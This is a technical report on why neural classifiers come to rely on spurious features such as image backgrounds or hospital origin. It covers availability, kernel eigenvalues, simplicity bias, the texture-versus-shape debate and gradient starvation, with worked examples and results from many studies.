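# Which Spurious Features Survive Training in Neural Classifiers, and What Determines Them

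## What a spurious feature is, and what it means for one to survive

A neural classifier sorts inputs such as photographs, X-rays or sentences into categories, using a rule it learns from labelled examples. The examples usually have several properties that correlate with the right label, and some of these, called spurious features, correlate with it only in those examples. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can score well on all the data its developers show it and then fail on other data. Many spurious features are usually present in the examples, but only some of them affect the trained network's predictions.

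Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A program that ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the usual measure, the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse within either hospital alone (0.805 and 0.733) than on the two pooled, as one would expect if part of its score came from telling them apart.

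Differences between the patients could also have caused those gaps, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the hospital became a strong predictor of pneumonia and the network relied on it more, scoring 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but 0.641 on those from Indiana.

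A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, partly because it used a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Later accounts tend to confuse the two networks. For example, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the pneumonia networks as relying on the tokens. The token result shows only that a network can easily identify the hospital from an image. The evidence that the pneumonia detector used the hospital comes from the experiment with shifted rates.

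Researchers often call this Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) brings together this and other labels for the same problem. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture and face relaxed slightly at the right number of taps. Hans answered correctly 50 times out of 56 when he could see the questioner, and 2 times out of 35 when he could not.

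Lecturers more often tell of an army neural network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. This probably never happened. Nobody has found a primary source, and the versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* contradict one another. In some, the network relies on the weather, and in others on the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The tanks are Russian in some versions and camouflaged in a forest in others. The story most likely began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

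### What training minimizes

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple model of the last step when there are two classes. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image is. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the class by the sign of the sum. In a deep network, the earlier layers compute the features, and training adjusts those layers too.

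A loss function turns each answer into a penalty, which is small when the network confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives the wrong one. Training uses gradient descent to search for weights that make the average loss over the training examples low. The computer works out how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the average loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

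Nothing in this procedure refers to the property the developer had in mind. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, under the loss, features differ only in how useful they are for predicting the label.

### Waterbirds and landbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest. The remaining waterbirds went in a forest, and the remaining landbirds went on an ocean or a lake.

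In a simplified version, waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the label in 95% of the training photographs. The bird's visible shape indicates the right class in 90% of them; in the rest, the bird is too small or too blurred. Within each class, the two kinds of mismatch are independent, so a blurred bird is no more likely than a sharp one to appear on the wrong background. Shape is the core feature, which the classifier is meant to use, and background is the spurious feature.

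| Which cues point to the true class | Share of training photographs | Share if backgrounds become random |
|---|---|---|
| Background and shape | 85.5% | 45% |
| Background only | 9.5% | 5% |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 45% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 5% |

When the two cues conflict, the background is about twice as likely as the shape to be right (0.095 to 0.045). If both kinds of error count equally, the rule with the fewest training errors therefore follows the background in every conflict. Since the cues otherwise agree, its predictions depend on the background alone, even though the shape is right 90% of the time. This rule errs 5% of the time. If the backgrounds become random, it errs 50% of the time, while a rule that followed the shape would still err only 10% of the time.

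Real networks usually output a probability rather than just a class, and the common loss functions reward accurate probabilities. The most accurate probability uses both cues. The background multiplies the odds by 19 in favour of the class it suggests, and the shape multiplies them by 9. When the cues agree, the odds are 171 to 1, and when they conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the class the background suggests. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore use the shape to adjust its confidence, but its predicted class would still always match the background.

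Judged by training error, the classifier is therefore right to use the proxy, because a classifier that ignored the background would make twice as many errors on the training photographs. The proxy causes trouble because the photographs the developer collected differ from the ones the developer cared about.

In many benchmarks, unlike in this example, the core feature predicts the training label better than the spurious one does. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the tasks in which the core feature predicts the training label perfectly, the spurious feature predicts it imperfectly, and the core feature is harder to learn. If a network follows the background in such a task, the explanation is chiefly that the background is easier to extract than the shape. The bird example deliberately leaves out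 this difference in difficulty, so even a learner that could extract both cues effortlessly would follow the background.

### What makes a feature spurious

Researchers do not agree on what "spurious" means. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) sorted 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Some papers gave several. Failure to generalize to new data was a reason in 44% of the papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harmfulness in 28%, and difference from human judgement in 18%. Only 4% used the definition from statistics, which is based on causation.

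On the statistical definition, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause, without either variable affecting the other. The bird example roughly fits: in the causal diagram of *Navigating Shortcuts*, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. But the definition includes some dependable correlations and excludes some misleading ones. Bell and Wang note that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the moon. Neither affects the other, yet each continues to predict the other, so a classifier that used this correlation might do reasonably well. Chest tubes, which Zech and colleagues warn about, are the opposite case. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so the tube is an effect of the condition. But a network that looked for tubes could do well on a hospital's archive and miss patients in the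 emergency department who have not had one inserted yet.

Another approach treats a feature as bad if it is brittle. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on average, and non-robust if an adversary can reverse that correlation by changing each image imperceptibly. To show that networks use non-robust features, they altered images very slightly so that a standard network classified each one as a chosen class, relabelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network on them. The new labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still classified unaltered test images well.

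This result shows why brittleness is the wrong criterion for calling a feature spurious. The non-robust features remained predictive on new photographs and would fail only if someone tampered with the pixels. A background is nearly the opposite case, because replacing a lake with a forest visibly changes the image. Some successful attacks on a network also do not exploit a feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these as "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

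That leaves failure under distribution shift, a change in how often different kinds of input occur with each label. Ye and colleagues explain "spurious" this way, and Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) formalize the idea in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part provides information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it adds no information. The bird example fits this definition exactly. In the training photographs, the background multiplies the odds by 19 even when the shape is already known. When backgrounds are random, the background does not change the odds.

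The rest of this report uses "spurious" in a slightly looser sense. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, while a core feature predicts it wherever the classifier is deployed. This definition requires us to specify where "elsewhere" is, because no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution. Bell and Wang complain, with some justification, that papers rarely do this. In the bird example, deployment means photographs with random backgrounds.

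Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the classifier's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that for a habitat classifier, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) from those that sampling creates, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

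### Three senses of survival

A spurious feature can survive training in three senses. In the weakest, the network encodes the feature, so a simple classifier given only the network's internal activity can predict whether the background was water. The second sense, reliance, is stronger. A network relies on the background if changing it without changing the bird changes the output. The third sense is harm, where this reliance causes errors in deployment.

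In practice, these can occur separately, and researchers need different tests for each. A network might encode the background without using it. It might also rely on the background for years without trouble, as long as waterbirds keep appearing on water. A claim that a classifier relies on a feature should also specify the output, because the ideal probabilistic classifier described above relies on the bird's shape for its confidence but not for its predicted class.

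Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, make similar distinctions for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A bird feeder is a correlated feature of the hummingbird category because the two often appear together. In their usage, it becomes a spurious feature when the classifier learns it, and a harmful one when a feeder with no hummingbird is enough for the classifier to answer "hummingbird". They found photographs on the web of feeders without hummingbirds, some with bees on them, that four ImageNet networks all labelled as hummingbirds. They checked every category by hand with the help of a visualization method and identified 322 spurious features in 233 categories.

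Neuhaus and colleagues use "harmful" to mean something closer to a demanding form of reliance than to harm in the third sense. They say that a feature like the feeder need not lower test accuracy. Any damage it does depends on how many images of empty feeders the deployed classifier receives.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of damage, so researchers divide the data into groups. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. In the bird example, 950 of the 1,000 training photographs fall in the majority groups and 50 in the minority groups (25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water). Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group. The rule that follows the background has an average error of 5% but a worst-group error of 100%. The rule that follows the shape has an error of 10% on both measures.

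Trained networks tend to fall between these two rules. The real Waterbirds set has 4,795 training pictures, far fewer of waterbirds than of landbirds, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures it was right 97.3% of the time on average and 60.0% of the time in its worst group. When they stopped after one pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, which is close to following the background alone. More recent results for standard training are better, but a gap remains. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 98.1% on average and 74.9% in the worst group.

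## Why networks prefer features that are easy to extract

In the simplified bird example, the network relied on the background because it matched the label more often than the bird's shape did. Networks also rely on backgrounds when the bird is the better predictor, so predictivity cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. The background must have had another advantage, which Hermann and colleagues call availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from the input.

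### Varying availability on its own

Experimenters cannot precisely set availability and predictivity separately in photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. For each example, they chose a label, +1 or −1, and drew each number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on μ for one label and −μ for the other. The sign of each number indicates the label, and μ alone determines how often the sign is correct. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 (μ ≈ 1.28) and gave the shortcut the same predictivity or less. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6.

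The network received neither number directly. Its input was a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions and the α's are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how often it is right. This covers both a feature with a strong signal and a feature that many inputs repeat. Hermann and colleagues also varied what they call nesting. They passed a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so that a learner had to undo those layers to recover it.

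Some reliance on the shortcut is justified in this set-up, because it carries information that the core feature lacks. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core number about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut number. The researchers tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers and scored how closely its answers followed the sign of the shortcut, minus how closely they followed the sign of the core feature. A network that used only the shortcut would score +1, and one that used only the core feature would score −1. To account for the justified reliance, they defined shortcut bias as the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score on the same grid.

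Each training set had 3,200 items, and the standard network had eight layers of 128 units. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured whichever one was amplified. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. Nesting had a similar effect, in that networks favoured the less deeply nested feature when the amplitudes were equal.

The bias also grew with the number of layers in the network when the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and the predictivity was 0.85. Linear models, which can only compute weighted sums, were nearly unbiased. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, whether the units were ReLUs (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) or tanh units (which squash their input to between −1 and 1).

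For images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and let the two hidden numbers set their colours, with the circle's colour as the shortcut. When both colours were equally predictive, the bias of ResNet-18, a standard image network, towards the circle grew with the circle's relative area. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even if it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or turning it grey all improved accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds. The background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, which probably explains much of its advantage.

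Availability depends on more than area. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) put a small star in the upper left corner of photographs, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star covered 7 by 8 pixels of a 96 by 96 image, or 0.6% of it, yet the network relied on it alone. Because the star was always in the same place, a weighted sum of a few pixels could tell gold from black, while no such sum can identify a truck.

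### Large eigenvalues come first

A network could undo any amplification by giving the amplified feature a smaller weight, but gradient descent does not start with that smaller weight. The theory of very wide networks describes how training proceeds. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a small training step on one changes the output on the other. The table's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set that training corrects independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. As Lim, Kim and Moon explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), under a squared-error loss a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error along a pattern remains after time t, where η is the step size.

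In a linear network, the kernel for two examples is proportional to their dot product, so a feature's eigenvalue grows with the square of its amplitude. If two unrelated features differ only in that one is four times as large, the larger one's eigenvalue is 16 times the smaller one's. By the time training has removed 99% of the error along the larger feature's pattern, it has removed only 25% of the error along the smaller one's. Copying a feature into 16 input coordinates has the same effect as multiplying it by four, because each copy adds its own term to the dot product. This is presumably why a large circle acts like an amplified number.

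A network can learn a feature sooner without relying on it more in the end. A linear network that trains for long enough corrects both patterns and reaches the same solution whatever the amplification, which is consistent with the near-absence of bias in linear models. The proof in Hermann and colleagues therefore concerns how much the function a kernel produces changes when one rescales a feature, rather than the speed of learning. For a linear kernel, the function is equally sensitive to both features. For a ReLU kernel, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, so availability and predictivity trade off directly. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, the values of μ are 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive feature by a factor of 1.24 would be enough to make the function more sensitive to it. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation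 and assumes little spread within each class, so I would trust it more for the direction of the bias than for the exact threshold.

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels change during training, and this seems to strengthen the same preference. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that each layer's weights come to amplify the inputs that most change the output, so a cue that already has a large effect gets amplified further. Across 121 classification tasks, the amplification this rule predicts had a median correlation above 0.85 with the trained weights. One of their networks detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities with 90.8% accuracy. Giving every face the same lips lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, while giving every face the same eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

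### Can availability be measured in real data?

In the artificial data, the experimenters chose the amplification. Lim and colleagues show that an imbalance in the data can play the same role. They model the training set as a set of clusters, such as waterbirds on water, and find that in a linear network the directions of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. These directions also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

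w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters.

The majority's advantage after training depends on the scatter within the clusters, and it disappears when there is no scatter. With the proportions of the bird example, each majority cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each minority cluster holds 2.5%. When m and v are both 1, the majority weight is 0.32 and the minority weight is 0.024, a ratio of 13 to 1. When v drops to 0.01 and m stays at 1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

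This result is compatible with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because the two papers use different baselines. Hermann and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature relative to that of an optimal classifier. The formula above gives the weights of the best linear fit to the training distribution, so those weights can be unequal and still be optimal.

Lim and colleagues also propose measuring availability in real data by how closely a set of labels aligns with the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel. When they enlarged a predictive patch on images of digits from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, its measured availability rose, as expected. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. This is weaker evidence for the measure than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had found the shortcut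 labels by inspecting the trained networks' predictions. The gap was also small. On Waterbirds, it was 0.015 ± 0.045 over five runs with the usual cross-entropy loss, and 0.018 ± 0.008 with squared error.

The shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. The measure therefore separates availability from predictivity less cleanly than the amplification factor does, and a high score alone cannot show that the network preferred a feature because it was easy to extract.

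The availability measure also fails when there are several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch. The network first learned to label every image a landbird, since most of the images show landbirds. The true labels match that answer more often than the background does, so their measured availability was higher. Yet the network's eventual predictions were closer to the background than to the true labels.

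Availability also depends on the starting weights. In a task where fur colour was a shortcut for telling dogs from cats, a network trained from scratch relied on the colour. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal. The measured availabilities also reversed, with colour more available to the first network and the animal more available to the second.

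### Rival accounts of "simple"

Researchers often explain these preferences by saying that networks favour simple features. They mean several different things by it.

One proposal is that a feature is easy to extract if a linear probe can already decode it from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as before. This account is practical because one can test a given network before training it. It also helps explain the dogs and cats example, because pretraining changes which features are decodable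 at the start. However, the experiment measured which features the networks encode, which does not show which ones they rely on to predict the label.

Another proposal equates simplicity with low frequency. A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes. During training, networks tend to fit the slowly varying part of a target first.

A third measure of how easy a feature is to extract is Boolean degree, which applies when all inputs are +1 or −1. It is the number of inputs that one must multiply together to get the answer. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) set the label to −x₁x₂, which has degree two, and added a degree-one shortcut x₃ that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. If λ is 0.1, the product of x₃ and the label averages 0.8, while the product of the label with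 either x₁ or x₂ averages zero. Training therefore pushes a weight on x₃ in a consistent direction from the first step, whereas a weight on x₁ is useful only in a unit that also has a suitable weight on x₂.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut feature, x₃, first and exponentially fast. Their main theorem shows that if counterexamples become rarer as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. Part of the cause is gradient starvation, which is discussed in the next section.

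*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines simplicity by description length and treats learning as a search for the shortest encoding of the training labels. The length of an encoding is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions. The first number is fixed, and the second grows with the data. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example, the shortcut gives the shorter encoding up to 5,000 examples, and the core rule does after that. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits switched features as this predicts.

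These accounts make the same predictions in easy cases, such as a colour against a handwritten digit, so experiments on such cases do little to distinguish them. They differ on the amplification experiments, where both features have a linear relation to the label. Counting how many inputs must be multiplied together gives no reason for a network to prefer either feature, but the frequency account favours the shortcut. If the core feature occupies a sixty-fourth of the shortcut's range, the output must change 64 times as steeply to use it.

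Description length and Boolean degree give different predictions for the x₁x₂ task. Written as a program, "multiply inputs 1 and 2" is only a few bits longer than "copy input 3". With λ at 0.1, the product rule saves about half a bit per example, so a learner that minimizes description length should prefer it after a few dozen examples, far sooner than a network learns it. Marty and colleagues can avoid this prediction because they measure length relative to the learner, whose built-in assumptions give some rules shorter descriptions than others. But their theory then assumes which rules are hard for the network, so it no longer explains why products are hard.

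Researchers also disagree about whether training is needed to produce the preference. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that networks with random weights compute, using frequency, polynomial order and how well the outputs compress. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units computed more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. So the architecture favours a certain level of complexity before training begins.

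Teney and colleagues then tested whether this affects which cue a network learns. The inputs were handwritten digits next to a band of colour, and both the digit and the colour intensity were proportional to the target value. They multiplied the input to every tanh, Gaussian or sine unit by a constant. When the constant was small, the networks learned the colour more easily. They did best on the digit at an intermediate value, and their accuracy on it fell again at larger values. The data were the same throughout, so changing this constant in the architecture was enough to change which cue the networks learned.

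This is strong evidence that a preference for the simplest cue is not universal among neural networks. It does not rule out a role for gradient descent, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge, and the kernel depends on the architecture. Hermann and colleagues found that extra layers increased the shortcut bias of ReLU networks, but Teney and colleagues found that depth did not change the complexity of random ReLU networks, so a preference for low complexity in random networks cannot fully explain the shortcut bias.

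### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about which features image networks extract easily is that they favour texture over shape. It comes from an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. They used style transfer to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and recorded which of the two classes people and networks chose. People mostly classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly used texture.

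*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 still classify images by texture rather than shape on 70–80% of trials in the original test. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) also found a bias towards texture in networks trained only on natural images, and a shift towards shape in networks trained first on line drawings.

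*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the style-transfer program used to make the test images painted texture over the background as well as the object. The texture therefore had a much larger pixel area than the shape, the same kind of advantage that biased ResNet-18 towards the larger circle. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background raises the networks' shape scores, so at least part of their apparent preference for texture came from how available the test images made it.

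Burgert and colleagues degraded one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy, while people kept 98%. When they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% after the shuffling, so the weakness depends at least partly on training.

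However, the comparison between 80% and 28% exaggerates the difference. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could hurt a network's performance for other reasons. The experiment shows that standard networks depend heavily on local shape, but it is weaker evidence that they depend little on texture.

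*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a further problem with the original test, which scores only answers that match the shape or the texture and restricts the network to a small set of classes. When networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21%, so about three answers in four were neither. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images with cleaner cues and scored how highly each network ranked the correct class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. The new score partly reflects how they selected classes and images, since they chose them to make both cues recognizable.

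The re-tests leave little support for a general preference for texture, and they do not establish one for shape either. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, it relied more on colour in most of the medical datasets and more on texture in aerial and satellite photographs, where fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns.

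## How one feature suppresses the learning of another

A feature that is easy to extract gets an early lead in training. That lead alone would not stop the network from learning a better feature later, but two effects reinforce it. While the weights on features are small, they grow in proportion to their size, so a small lead widens. Once one feature classifies most of the training examples correctly, those examples produce little gradient, so the network learns other features more slowly.

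### Small leads compound

Consider a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear units, and a feature x that is either +1 or −1. The first layer multiplies x by a and the second multiplies the result by b, so the feature adds abx to the output. Let u = ab be the feature's effective weight, and let g be its training signal, meaning how fast the average loss falls as u increases. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

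da/dt = gb and db/dt = ga,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Each weight's growth depends on the other weight, because changing a barely affects the output while b is close to zero. If a and b are equal, these equations combine into du/dt = 2gu.

Under squared error (half the squared difference between output and label), g starts out equal to c, the feature's correlation with the label. For a feature that matches the label in a fraction p of examples, c is 2p − 1 when the classes are equally common. Early in training, therefore,

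du/dt = 2cu, so u(t) = u(0)e^(2ct).

This growth is exponential. If two features start with the same tiny weight, one with c = 0.9 (right 95% of the time) and the other with c = 0.5 (right 75% of the time), the ratio of their weights is e^(0.8t), which is about 55 at t = 5. In a network with a single layer of weights, each effective weight would at first grow at a constant rate c, so the ratio would be only 1.8.

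The exponential law holds only while u is small. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the whole curve from du/dt = 2u(c − u). The weight rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at c. If both features start at one millionth, the better predictor reaches half its final weight at t = 7.6 and the worse one at t = 13.1. The derivation assumes a linear network, uncorrelated inputs, and starting weights that keep the features from interacting. A network with tanh units followed similar curves on one task, but Saxe and colleagues expect the similarity to depend on the problem.

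Compounding gets stronger with depth. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) extended the growth law to classification losses and to more layers. With three layers of equal weights, growth is proportional to u^(4/3) instead of u. If the two features again start at one millionth, then by the time the better predictor reaches 0.1, it is 1.8 times as large as the other with one layer, about 170 times with two, and about 9,500 times with three. This may partly explain why Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks. However, the equation assumes equal starting weights in every layer, which ordinary random initialization does not provide.

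Availability multiplies the growth rate in the same law. If a feature is k times as large in the input, its early growth rate is 2kc, so a spurious feature with c = 0.9 outgrows a perfect core feature once it is more than 1.11 times as large. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of this form for very wide networks, which learn the spurious feature faster at first if its amplitude times its correlation with the label exceeds the core feature's amplitude.

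In the setting of Saxe and colleagues, the features do not interact, so the weaker one is learned later but still reaches its full weight. One feature can suppress another only if they share a training signal.

### How much signal is left

Classifiers usually train on logistic loss or its extension to many classes, cross-entropy. The loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's contribution to the gradient is

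1/(1 + e^m).

An undecided example (m = 0) contributes 0.5, one with a margin of 3 contributes about 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 contributes about 0.95. Under this loss, g starts at half the correlation, so early growth is half as fast as given above.

Now let the core feature always match the label and the spurious feature match it in a fraction p of examples. Suppose the network has learned only the spurious feature, with effective weight w. Majority examples then have margin w and minority examples have margin −w. Majority examples push w up and minority examples push it down, so the net push is

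p/(1 + e^w) − (1 − p)/(1 + e^(−w)).

This is zero at w = log(p/(1 − p)), where the spurious feature settles. At that weight, each majority example contributes 1 − p to the gradient and each minority example contributes p. More weight on the core feature would improve every example, so the contributions add up, and the core feature's signal is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Before the network learned the spurious feature, every example contributed 0.5, and so the core feature's signal was 0.5.

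| Share of examples where the spurious feature is right (p) | Weight at which it settles | Signal left for the core feature | Slowdown in the core feature's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.375 | 1.3 times |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.18 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.020 | 25 times |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 250 times |

The minority group supplies half of the remaining signal, however small the group is. At p = 0.95, for example, that half comes from 5% of the examples.

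The slowdown causes a long delay because the core feature is still in its exponential phase. In the two-layer network, its effective weight takes 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1 at full signal. With the spurious feature in place, the same growth takes 24 units at p = 0.95 and 116 at p = 0.99.

This sketch assumes that the network computes a weighted sum of just two features, that the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and that training follows the average gradient over unlimited data. It also assumes that the weight on the spurious feature settles before the weight on the core feature has grown noticeably. Because the core feature predicts the label better, this requires the spurious feature to be more available.

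Under these assumptions, the spurious feature can delay learning of the core feature but cannot prevent it, because some signal always remains and the core feature eventually outweighs the spurious one. But a real network can also lower the loss on examples that contradict the spurious feature by memorizing them, which removes the signal they would have supplied for learning the core feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this memorization even in a linear task where the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

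The slowdown also occurs under squared error. The spurious feature settles at a weight of 2p − 1, and the core feature's signal falls from 1 to 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p), the same proportional drop as under logistic loss. Under both losses, an example's gradient shrinks as its loss falls.

### The origin of "gradient starvation"

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in 2018 for a slightly different situation. In their model, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction q of them also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class. Training stops once the network reaches a set confidence on every example of the class. They proved that the rare feature's weight stays below q times the common feature's weight. If the required confidence is 99.99% and q is 0.1, the network's confidence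 on an input containing only the rare feature is at most 72%.

The bound mostly reflects how often each feature occurs. If every example contributed a constant gradient, the rare feature would grow q times as fast as the common one, and the limit would be the same. Starvation lowers the rare feature's weight further because the examples that contain it also contain the common feature and soon have large margins.

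In one experiment, a standard network was trained to classify photographs of cats and dogs after the dogs had been brightened and the cats darkened. It classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing, so it evidently relied on brightness. The experiment does not distinguish gradient starvation from a simple preference for easily extracted features, because brightness was both perfectly predictive and very easy to extract.

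*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines starvation. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that the stronger of two partly overlapping features starves the weaker one in very wide networks trained on two classes with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Unlike the sketch above, this theorem describes the network at the end of training. Weight decay penalizes extra weight on the weaker feature, and that weight does little to reduce the classification loss when the stronger feature already gives most examples a large margin.

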